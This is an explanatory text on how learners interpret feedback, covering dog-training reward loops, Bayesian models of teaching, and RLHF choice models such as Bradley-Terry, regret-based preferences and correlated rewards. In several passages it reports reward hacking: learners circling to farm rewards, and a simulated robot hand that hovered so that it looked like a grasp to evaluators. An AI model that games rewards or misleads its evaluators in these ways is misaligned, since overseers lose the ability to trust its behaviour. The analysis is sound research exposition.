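If Fido walks straight in, he earns 4 points. But he can stop outside the door, step back and step forward again. On each lap he loses 0.5 points and earns 1, so he ends up where he was with 0.5 points more. He has time for three laps before going in, which brings his total to 5.5. If the day had no end, he would do best never to go in.

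| Penalty for a step back | Net gain per lap | Total for going straight in | Total with three laps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

The owner can remove the loop by raising the penalty above 1 or by rewarding Fido only when he reaches the house. A very impatient dog would also skip the loop. With a penalty of 0.5, Fido does best to go straight in if each step of delay cuts a reward's value by more than about 18%. For this reason, some engineers have built programs that give most weight to immediate rewards, but such programs are worse at applying what they learn to later actions.

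### What people do

Ho and colleagues had people train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to the house, and the other four tiles were garden. People gave feedback on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (a few treats), with −0.5 for scolding, 0 for nothing and 0.5 for praise.

In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single steps, each by a different dog. Ho and colleagues then added up the feedback for a six-step lap that went along the path, cut through the garden and returned to the start. A dog would have gained 1.20 on average from this lap. They also asked people which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to no feedback, and counted a loop through the garden only if the person thought a dog would prefer its mixture. Even so, 36 of the 39 people created at least one loop.

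Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, as if to tell the dog that the path was a good place to be. The researchers had not predicted this second pattern, which also creates loops because the dog can walk back and forth along the path.

Teachers may reward each step at first and stop once the dog has learned the route. To test this, the researchers programmed a dog to improve regardless of feedback, then walk the six-step lap on the last day. After two perfect days, people's feedback for the lap still totaled 0.67. In another version, after seven perfect days, it totaled 0.19, which was not reliably above zero. People seem to phase out rewards, but slowly. They were still rewarding the correct steps at the end, and a teacher who had noticed the loop could have removed it much sooner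 by scolding a little harder.

In three further studies, each with 180 people, the feedback did train the learner. Some learners tried to collect as much reward as possible, and others treated feedback as a sign of which steps were correct. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind consistently went into the house. The reward-maximisers often paced up and down the path. People did not respond by cutting the rewards for steps along the way, and in one study they gave slightly more to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting those rewards. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy on his way to the bathroom.

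Simulated teachers who used incentives well could train every learner, including reward-maximisers. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people do not design their feedback for a reward-maximiser. They are weaker evidence about what people have in mind, since a teacher who never thought of loops would also create them. It is unclear whether parents create such loops in everyday life, and whether children exploit them.

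### Payment and message

The two kinds of learner differ in their likelihoods. Suppose the learner takes action a in situation s and receives feedback f. A learner that treats feedback as a payment assumes that f is the reward itself. For a possible reward function r,

P(f | s, a, r) = 1 if f = r(s, a), and 0 otherwise

The learner then looks for the course of action with the largest total reward. It does not need to work out why the teacher rewards some steps and not others.

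A learner that treats feedback as a message asks what goal would lead a teacher to respond this way. In Ho and colleagues' version, for a possible goal g,

P(f | s, a, g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2f)) if a is the right step for g

P(f | s, a, g) = 1 / (1 + exp(2f)) if it is not

The number 2 sets how reliably the learner expects the teacher to reward right steps and punish wrong ones. Dividing one formula by the other gives a likelihood ratio of exp(2f), so praise (f = 0.5) favours "right" by 2.7 to 1, a treat (f = 1) favours "right" by 7.4 to 1, and a scolding favours "wrong" by 2.7 to 1.

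The dog has two possible steps from the first tile. If it considers them equally likely to be right and then gets praise for going up, the probability that up is right rises to 73%. After three rounds of praise it is 95%, the same as for the guest who chose tea three times. Rewards for walking towards the house and scoldings for walking away both suggest that the dog should go in. Another lap would bring more praise, but this learner uses praise only as evidence of which steps are right.

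In this model, silence (f = 0) carries no information. Real trainers differ in when they stay silent, and Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) wrote learning algorithms that account for the trainer's strategy. Suppose a trainer scolds 80% of wrong steps and never praises. Silence then follows every right step but only a fifth of wrong ones, so it favours "right" by 5 to 1. With a trainer who praises 80% of right steps and never scolds, silence favours "wrong" by the same ratio.

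People also seem to expect punishment to work as a message. According to *Punishment*, they expect a punishment that communicates disapproval but leaves the offender no worse off to be as effective as one that does the offender harm. Still, what a punishment communicates depends partly on its being unpleasant. A teacher could hardly use electric shocks to mean "correct", because shocks hurt.

### Feedback as a choice among options

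Besides praising a robot, a person can tell it what to do by demonstrating the task, pushing its arm or switching it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes that a robot can interpret all of these with the softmax rule if it knows which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for. An option's utility is then how much the person values the behaviour it stands for.

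| What the person does | Options | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes | The two routes | The route they pick |
| Demonstrates a route | Every route they could have shown | The route they show |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The planned movement, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | The movement so far, followed by standing still |
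| Praises or punishes | Praise or punishment | For praise, what the robot did; for punishment, what the person expected it to do |

The last row is based on studies in which people judged a robot relative to their expectations. Suppose a robot tidies a room to a standard worth 3 to its owner, and β = 1. An owner who expected a standard worth 2 will praise the robot 73% of the time, while one who expected 4 will praise it 27%. Rising expectations might also explain why people gave the improving dog smaller rewards for the same steps.

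Spoken instructions also fit this scheme. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving. But someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so, and the robot can infer this by considering what other instructions the person could have given. The listener who hears "blue" and bets on the blue square uses the same reasoning.

How the person chooses to intervene is also informative. If someone switches the robot off when they could have nudged its arm, the robot can infer that a nudge would not have been enough. But this inference goes wrong if the person was carrying shopping and could only reach the switch. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which arises because the robot never sees which options the person had.

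### When the person isn't teaching

A robot can also be wrong about whether someone is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches a person cross a park and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person just wants to get across, so if the grass is allowed, they take the grass or the pavement with equal probability. A person who is teaching always takes the grass when it is allowed, to show the robot that it is. Both keep to the pavement when the grass isn't allowed.

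Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the probability that grass is allowed at 33%. If it assumes the person is teaching, it puts the probability at 0%, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person is in fact literal, a robot that assumes teaching may become certain that grass is forbidden when it is allowed.

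The table shows how well the robot does on average if its score is 1 minus the squared error in its probability.

| The person is | The robot assumes the person is | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 1.00 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.94 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.83 |
| Literal | Teaching | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that no task can reverse this order, although some scores may tie. The proof compares neighbouring rows. When the person is teaching, the robot that assumes teaching does at least as well as any other, because it responds best to that person. The robot that assumes a literal person does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher chooses demonstrations to help it. When the person is literal, the robot that assumes a literal person responds best, so it does at least as well as the one that assumes teaching. Taking a teacher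 literally is therefore never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher.

Milli and Dragan then tested this on data from people. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) had found that people change their demonstrations when they are trying to teach. In the data Milli and Dragan used, 60 people moved through grids with three colours of tile, and each colour was either safe or carried a penalty. Those who knew that another person would learn from their route tended to visit more of the safe colours and to cross safe tiles repeatedly.

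As the proof implies, the robot that assumed teaching did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, it was no better than the literal robot and slightly less accurate. Only 70% of those people fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations with that mixture, the teaching robot's accuracy fell to 90% but was still higher than the literal robot's. People must therefore also have departed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified.

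A model that predicted people's routes better did not help the teaching robot. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better predictions can lead to worse inferences. In the example, the robot's prior treats two goals as equally likely when one is twice as common in the data, and the model that predicts worse happens to make an error that cancels the error in the prior. With the right prior, the better predictor would have done equally well, but in practice a developer rarely knows how common each goal is.

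The result shows that the extra information in a teacher's behaviour is useful only if the robot has a good model of how that person teaches, not that robots should always take people literally. In the dog experiments, unlike in the grid experiment, the learners that assumed a teacher did much better. One difference is that praise and scolding are almost always meant for the learner, whereas people often walk across a park for their own reasons.

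### When the teacher misjudges the learner

Even a sincere teacher can give misleading feedback if they are wrong about what the learner did. In an early OpenAI experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, so the evaluators approved.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose applying the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. The approval would then count in favour of grasping, not hovering. They describe behaviour by its features, and assume that a person's rating adds up the features they believe are present, each multiplied by how much they care about it:

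rating = sum of [believed amount of feature × value of feature]

true value = sum of [actual amount of feature × value of feature]

If the system has a model of what the evaluator believes, it can use the ratings to solve for the evaluator's values and then apply those values to the actual features. Suppose a programmer rates a piece of code at +1 because it works, without noticing that it has a security flaw. If the system treats the programmer as having seen everything, it will infer that working code with this flaw is worth +1. If its model includes the fact that the programmer missed the flaw, it will infer only that working code is worth +1, leaving the value of the flaw unknown.

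Suppose the programmer spots a similar flaw in another piece of working code and rates that code at −3. The flaw must be worth −4, so the first piece was worth −3 as well. The system has corrected the first rating without asking the programmer to look again. But if the programmer never notices such a flaw, the ratings will be consistent with any value for the flaw, including a positive one.

This makes the method most useful when evaluators miss a problem only some of the time. The method also needs an accurate account of the evaluators' beliefs, which is hard to get. Lang and Forré show that the account need not be exact, as long as it can represent every combination of ratings and true values that the correct one could, and the ratings leave no ambiguity. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

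### Working out what a learner knows

Good teachers also need to know what the learner has not yet understood. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this with a puzzle. A student moves down a network of circles, collecting points, but knows only some of the lines that connect the circles. The model, as the teacher, sees the whole network and the student's route, and can reveal one line.

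Suppose the student collects 2 points, then 1, then 1 at the bottom, unaware that another line leads from the second circle to one worth 3. The student would take that line if they knew about it, so the teacher should reveal it. A teacher who ignores the student's knowledge could use a simpler rule and reveal the line that joins the circles with the most points. This rule might pick the same line here, so the researchers compared the teachers' choices across 20 networks and their mirror images.

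The researchers tested 12 language models, the newest from 2025. Most taught well, and a Bayesian teacher that infers which lines the student is missing best explained their choices. People varied more, with some reasoning about the student and others relying on simple rules. People taught better when they marked three lines the student probably didn't know before choosing one to teach, and they continued to do better after the researchers removed this step. The language models could also mark plausible lines, but doing so did not reliably improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse.

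Harootonian and colleagues caution that a good fit does not prove that a model represents the student's knowledge, because the model might have learned a complicated rule that usually gives the same answers. The failure of the marking exercise is some reason for doubt, although a model that already made the inference would gain little from it. The study tested the models only as teachers, so it does not show how they would interpret feedback from a person.

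A learner receiving feedback has to work out what the teacher thinks it knows. Ho and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one when the teacher did not know their ability, and the reverse when the teacher did. Someone who gets warm praise for an easy sum may conclude that the teacher expected them to fail, while criticism of a decent attempt may mean that the teacher thinks they can do better. The likelihoods for Fido's training cannot capture this, because they depend only on whether a step was right. They would also have to depend on what the teacher believes the learner knows and what the teacher expects it to do next.

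## Comparing two answers to train a language model

Developers of language models often show an annotator a question and two answers, then ask which answer is better. This choice is a simpler form of feedback than praise or a demonstration. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such choices, infer what people value in an answer, and train the language model to provide it.

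*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the process in three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate answers that people have written. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers based on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The second stage uses comparisons because people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

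In one example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, a user asks who the South African president is. The first answer is "Jacob Zuma". The second answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, because political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer, perhaps because it was more accurate, more detailed or more cautious, but a single choice doesn't show which.

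### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, the developer needs a choice model. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the softmax rule for two options. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

The developer looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. If 75 out of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference between the two scores at β = 1 is log(75/25), or about 1.1. This method, called maximum likelihood, uses only part of Bayes' rule. It has no prior, and it produces one best guess instead of a posterior over possible rewards.

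Annotators can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model might give. Developers therefore usually build the reward model from a language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. This reward model can then score answers nobody has compared.

As with tea and coffee, comparisons reveal only β times the difference in reward between two answers. Adding 5 to every answer's score doesn't change any of the probabilities. If every label has the same β, its value is arbitrary, so developers commonly set it to 1.

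The last stage of training exaggerates what the reward model has learned. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and the penalty for moving away from it has weight τ. The optimal language model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. With τ = 0.25, a reward difference of 1.1 becomes odds of 81 to 1. The trained model will give answer A 99% of the time, although only 75% of annotators preferred it.

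### What the model assumes about annotators

The standard version of this method makes strong assumptions about the people who supply the labels.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Each answer has a stable value to the annotator | An annotator has no preference until asked, and the wording of the question affects which one they form |
| Errors in different labels are independent | Many annotators mistake a confident tone for accuracy |
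| Annotators share the same tastes | Experts want only the code, and beginners want an explanation |
| All labels are equally reliable | An annotator rushes through the last fifty pairs |

Some of these failures do little harm. Suppose 75% of annotators would choose the sounder of two answers, but 40% of the labels are random because people weren't paying attention. The sounder answer then gets 65% of the labels, and the fitted difference in reward shrinks from 1.1 to 0.6. The sounder answer still has the higher reward, and more labels will make the developer more certain of that.

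More labels don't help if people make the same mistake. Suppose the worse answer sounds more convincing, so three labels out of four favour it. Write d for the reward of the sound answer minus the reward of the worse one. The probability of one label for the sound answer and three against it is

[1 / (1 + exp(−βd))] × [1 / (1 + exp(βd))]³

This is highest when the model predicts that people will choose the sound answer a quarter of the time, which happens at d = −1.1/β, so the fitted difference is negative at every fixed β.

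| β on the label for the sound answer | β on each of the three other labels | Fitted difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −11 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

Lowering β for every label makes the mistake bigger. If annotators choose almost at random, only a huge difference in reward could produce a three-to-one split.

The difference d can turn positive if β varies between labels. Each label pulls d towards the answer it favours, with a strength proportional to β when d is zero. The sound answer therefore gets the higher reward if the β values of the labels for it add up to more than those of the labels against it. One label with a β of 0.9 outweighs three with a β of 0.1 but only balances three with a β of 0.3.

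This correction is cruder than modelling the bias itself. A label with β near zero has almost no effect on the reward model, whereas an observer who understands temptation can learn something about Alice's preferences from her visit to the donut shop.

### A separate β for each label

A developer who wants to vary β in this way has to decide which labels to trust. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give this job to a language model. This AI judge estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. The researchers then set

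β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. On their larger dataset they used k = 30 and θ = 0.40.

| Estimated probability of bias (D) | β |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

With these settings of the formula, the reward model learns from labels with a D below about 0.3, while labels with a D above 0.5 have almost no effect.

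The estimate depends on the answer the annotator chose as well as on the question. Suppose a patient has heart failure, but their chart mentions asthma. An annotator who prefers an answer that considers only asthma has probably given too much weight to the chart, an error psychologists call anchoring. An annotator who prefers an answer that considers heart failure has avoided this error, so their label should keep a high β.

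If β depended only on how misleading the question is, all the labels on a question would have the same β, including those from these two annotators, and the majority would still win. Horter and colleagues tried such a version on their smaller dataset, and the resulting language model gave the sound answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% when β was fixed at 1.

The smaller dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including the conjunction fallacy from the Linda problem. The larger has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. For each question, the researchers kept one sound option and one that matched the bias, then created three labels for the biased option and one for the sound option to imitate annotators who usually fall for the bias. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train the language model Mistral 7B, and tested the trained language model on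 new questions.

| Language model | Sound answers, larger dataset | Sound answers, smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% | About 41% |
| Trained with the same β for every label | About 1.7% | 9–10% |
| Trained with β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Under a fixed β, the language model gave far fewer sound answers than the simulated annotators did, because training exaggerates a majority preference. Choosing β at random for each label did no better. Using the judge's estimates instead reversed the effect, and the model gave sound answers more often than before training. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, stayed about the same. With a different language model, Qwen3-8B, the share of sound answers rose from 45.8% to 60.0%.

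### Where the right answers came from

The results show that changing β can stop a reward model from learning a majority's mistake. They are weaker evidence that the method recovers what annotators really want, because no annotators took part. The researchers created the labels themselves and knew which answer was right.

The smaller dataset adds little support. Only 21 of its questions were in the test, and the improvement over the untrained model could easily be due to chance. The larger dataset had 2,900 test questions, and the improvement there was clear.

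That improvement depended on how accurately the judge identified the biased answer. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The judge's errors did not make the model worse than one trained with a fixed β, but that model was already wrong almost every time.

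Another test suggests that the judge supplied information about which answer was better, as well as filtering the labels. In this test, each question had one label for the sound answer and one for the biased answer, so the labels cancelled out and contained no information about which was better. The language model still gave the sound answer 82.7% of the time with the judge's β values, compared with 47.9% with a fixed β. It had evidently learned to reproduce the preferences of the judge, whose own accuracy on a separate set of questions was 82.2%.

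This result is still useful because the judge for the larger dataset, a version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, was no larger than the model it helped to train. Horter and colleagues suggest that a language model may be able to recognise a bias that it cannot avoid in its own answers. If so, a developer might do just as well by discarding the human labels and training on the judge's choices. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with this simpler alternative.

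The researchers also used the known answers in two smaller ways. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check whether the judge tended to pick the wrong answer, and reversed its scores where it did. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated sound choices from biased ones. A developer could do the same for questions about probability, but most comparisons in RLHF involve questions with no correct answer, such as how detailed a recipe should be or how warm a letter of condolence should sound.

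Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer could be paternalistic. They reply that their method reinterprets choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people are less rational. They add that people may accept a chatbot's answers with little question, so developers shouldn't pass human biases on to it without thinking.

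The reply is convincing for a logical error such as the conjunction fallacy, which most people would want to correct once they understood it. It is less convincing when a bias and a preference can produce the same choice. For example, someone who takes a sure $10 over a better gamble may have misjudged the amounts or need the money that night, and the judge has to guess which.

A better test would use real annotators. Researchers could collect quick judgements, explain the possible bias to the same people, and let them reconsider. If a reward model built using the judge's β values matched the reconsidered choices better than the judge's own picks did, the human labels would be adding useful information.

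### Judging by regret

Changing β alters only how reliably people are assumed to compare the rewards of two options, but they may be comparing something else. This possibility matters most when annotators see only part of a task, such as two short clips of a robot at work. The usual model adds up the reward within each clip and applies the softmax rule to the totals.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. If chance plays no part in the task,

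regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

Suppose a delivery van loses one point for each step and starts five steps from its destination. One clip shows it driving two steps towards the destination, and the other shows it driving two steps away. Both clips cost two points, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent. The best total the van can still score is −5 from the start, −3 after driving closer and −7 after driving away. The regret is therefore 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, and applying the softmax rule to the negative regret predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

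The usual model can even favour a worse clip. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. A second car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty, so the usual model favours it.

Under the usual model, comparisons also can't fully determine the reward. Adding two points to the reward for every step changes none of the predicted choices if both clips have the same number of steps. But each step now earns a point instead of costing one, so the van does best to keep driving and never arrive, much like the dog that walks in circles. Knox and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons based on regret, a developer can recover a reward function that leads to the right behaviour.

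To see which model describes people better, the researchers taught 50 people the rules and points of a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from them. The regret model predicted their choices modestly better. It typically gave the option a person chose a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the usual model and 50% for guessing. With about 18 to 90 comparisons to learn from, the regret model also led to near-perfect driving more often than the usual model did. With 180 or more, both models always led to near-perfect driving.

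The models can also predict different preferences when luck affects the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Given a clip in which someone buys a winning ticket and a clip in which nobody buys a ticket, an annotator who judges outcomes will prefer the first, and one who judges decisions will prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the question they are asked.

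The choice between the two models makes no difference for most comparisons in RLHF today. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that the models give the same predictions when both options start from the same point, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same question meet these conditions. The choice matters more when annotators judge unfinished work or one part of a long task.

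In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply regret to reasoning that a language model writes step by step. They argue that someone who reads half a solution judges it partly by where it seems to be going. Their method, RePO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. RePO adds a term for how the rest of the answer departs from what an ideal model would write.

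On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, a small language model won 55% of comparisons when trained with RePO, 52% with KTO (a method based on prospect theory) and 33% with DPO, after an adjustment for length. KTO did better than RePO on another test, Arena-Hard. RePO seems to be a good training method, but these experiments don't show that human annotators judge by regret, because the comparisons used for training were synthetic, and those for mathematics ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones.

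### Training annotators to fit the model

Developers could also keep the choice model and change how annotators compare options. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They encouraged some people to compare the total reward in each clip and others to compare regret, then checked whether each group's choices fitted the intended model better than a control group's did.

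| Intervention | People per group | Closer to total reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the total reward or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game and test it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | No reliable change |

The first intervention isn't practical, because a developer who could display the true reward wouldn't need to learn it. The last is the easiest to carry out, because it changes only the question people are asked. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

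The wording of a question can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to encourage one way of comparing clips reliably moved people towards a different one.

The researchers suspect that people who learned to calculate regret were too tired to apply it to a second game. There was also less room for improvement. In that game, people with no special training fitted the regret model better than people trained to use total reward fitted the total-reward model. This supports Knox and colleagues' view that judging by regret comes naturally, although the groups were small.

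Choices that fit the choice model more closely did not always produce a better reward function. When people learned to compare total reward and the developer's model assumed they were doing so, the rewards learned from their choices led to worse driving than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a gap in what such comparisons can reveal, which means that annotators can follow a rule correctly without providing the information the developer needs.

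The method also depends on separating what people value from how they express it. That was possible in the game because everyone had learned the same points. When annotators compare two replies to a grieving user, nobody can give them a table of points, and instructions about what to look for may change what they seem to value.

Annotators may also answer differently depending on what they think their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their judgements when they believed their answers would train a system, sometimes to teach it a norm they did not follow themselves. A developer who treated those judgements as ordinary preferences would mistake what people wanted to teach the system for what they preferred themselves.

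### Careless annotators and unusual tastes

If some annotators are more careful than others, a developer can estimate a separate β for each. Suppose that on a set of similar pairs, one annotator picks the more detailed answer 88% of the time and another picks it 60% of the time. Their log odds are 2.0 and 0.4. If both value detail equally, the first annotator's β is about five times as high, so the developer should give more weight to that person's labels.

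Horter and colleagues list several earlier methods of this kind. Some let β vary with the annotator or their expertise, since someone may judge chemistry reliably but not poetry. Others let it depend on the type of feedback, or on signs that a comparison was difficult, such as how long the annotator took.

These methods help when the errors come mainly from certain people or situations, but not when everybody tends to make the same mistake on the same question, because all the labels then get a similar β.

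They can also mistake an unusual taste for carelessness. The annotator who picks the detailed answer 60% of the time might be careful but value detail less. Both explanations fit these pairs equally well, but other kinds of comparisons can help. If the same person almost always rejects answers with factual errors, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation for their choices about detail.

A single reward model can't represent such differences. Suppose 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. At β = 1, the reward model will give short answers a reward 0.4 units higher, as if every user mildly preferred them. If the language model starts out giving both equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, it will end up giving short answers 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer long answers will almost never get one.

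Developers could instead learn a separate reward for each user or group if they record who made each choice. If they have only anonymous comparisons of two answers, the differences between people's preferences may be impossible to recover. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) illustrates this with six language models, a to f, and two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them from f to a. In the second, ten equally large groups each rank the models differently.

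The rankings in the second population are arranged so that every pair of models gets the same split as in the first population. For example, in both populations 60% of people prefer a to b, and 60% prefer a to f. The Bradley–Terry model therefore produces the same leaderboard for both, with a first and f last.

If each person tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of people in the first have to choose from their three least favourite models. A developer who saw only the comparisons could not tell which population they were serving.

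### What three answers reveal

A person's preferences are often correlated. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* gives the example of voters who favour gun control being more likely to favour government-sponsored child care. A system that modelled these correlations could use a few of a person's choices to predict many others.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that comparisons of two options cannot reveal these correlations, however many people take part, but that rankings of three can. As a simplified example, suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so comparing two answers at a time can't distinguish the populations.

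| | Two opposed groups | All orders equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| Rank B first out of three | 0% | 33% |

The two populations differ in the last row. This difference matters to the developer because a system that offers both A and C will give everyone in the first population their favourite, but only two thirds of people in the second.

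Annotators don't have to rank all three answers if the developer also has comparisons of pairs. People who prefer B to C either put B first or have the order A, B, C. So the share with the order A, B, C is the share who prefer B to C minus the share who put B first. In the example, that share is 50% in the first population and 17% in the second.

The proof concerns the correlated probit, a standard model in which utilities across the population follow a bell curve with one dimension for each option, and the utilities of different options can be correlated. With three or more options, infinitely many patterns of correlation produce exactly the same frequencies of choices between pairs, but only one pattern fits the frequencies of three-way rankings, apart from shifting or rescaling all the utilities.

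Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give a method for finding that pattern. The number of rankings it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and they prove that no method can do much better in this respect. However, the number proven to be enough also depends on how rare the rarest order is, and halving that order's frequency multiplies the number by more than 16 million. In their experiments, they instead fitted the model by maximum likelihood.

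One experiment used a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two other items the person would prefer. An ordinary softmax model ignores that ranking and makes the same prediction for everyone.

| Model | Correct predictions, sushi | Correct predictions, Netflix films |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 66% | 61% |
| Correlated tastes, learned from pairs | 65% | 56% |
| Correlated tastes, learned from threes | 68% | 61% |

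Learning correlations from pairs made the predictions worse, because the model found patterns the data could not support. Learning them from threes removed that problem but predicted only slightly better than the ordinary model. Many items were popular or unpopular with most people, which a single set of utilities can capture.

The correlations made more difference when the researchers used the models to choose a menu of the best two kinds of sushi. The ordinary model selected fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The correlated model selected tuna and sea urchin. Many people dislike sea urchin, but those who love it tend to be less keen on tuna, so more people found their favourite on this menu. A developer who wants a chatbot to offer two different drafts of a letter faces the same problem.

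Three-way rankings still require a choice model. A bell curve describes two sharply opposed groups poorly, and a bias that affects most annotators will also affect their rankings. The model also assumes that the utility a person assigns to an answer does not depend on the other answers listed. The decoy effect is evidence against this, since adding a third option can change people's preference between the first two. Having annotators rank three answers could therefore reveal how their tastes are related but also change some of the choices the developer wants to learn from.

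## Teaching a language model to update its view of a user

Developers usually finish training a language model before most of its users start using it. A user with unusual tastes can only reveal them in conversation, so the model has to infer them from a few choices, as the children did with Squirrel's toys.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this by having language models act as travel assistants. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user picked, but not why. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

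Each simulated user had a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of a flight's four features. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and a weight of 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones. The user multiplied each feature of a flight by its weight, added up the results, and always picked the flight with the highest total. Five possible weights on four features give 625 combinations, and excluding the user who is indifferent to everything leaves 624.

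### One update by hand

There are only 624 types of user, so a program that Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule to all of them exactly. It starts by giving every type the same probability. The likelihood of a user's pick is 1 for each type that would have made it and 0 for the others, so each pick rules out some types and leaves the rest equally likely. The program then averages the preference weights of the remaining types and recommends the flight that scores best on those averages.

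The calculation is short with two features and four types. Price and duration here run from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

| Type of user | Weights on price and duration | Flight A (price 0.1, duration 0.9) | Flight B (0.8, 0.1) | Flight C (0.4, 0.4) | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | −1, 0 | −0.10 | −0.80 | −0.40 | A |
| Time only | 0, −1 | −0.90 | −0.10 | −0.40 | B |
| Both equally | −1, −1 | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.80 | C |
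| Price twice as much as time | −1, −0.5 | −0.55 | −0.85 | −0.60 | A |

Suppose the user picks A. The second and third types would not have picked A, so "price only" and "price twice as much" now each have a 50% probability. Their average weights are −1 on price and −0.25 on duration.

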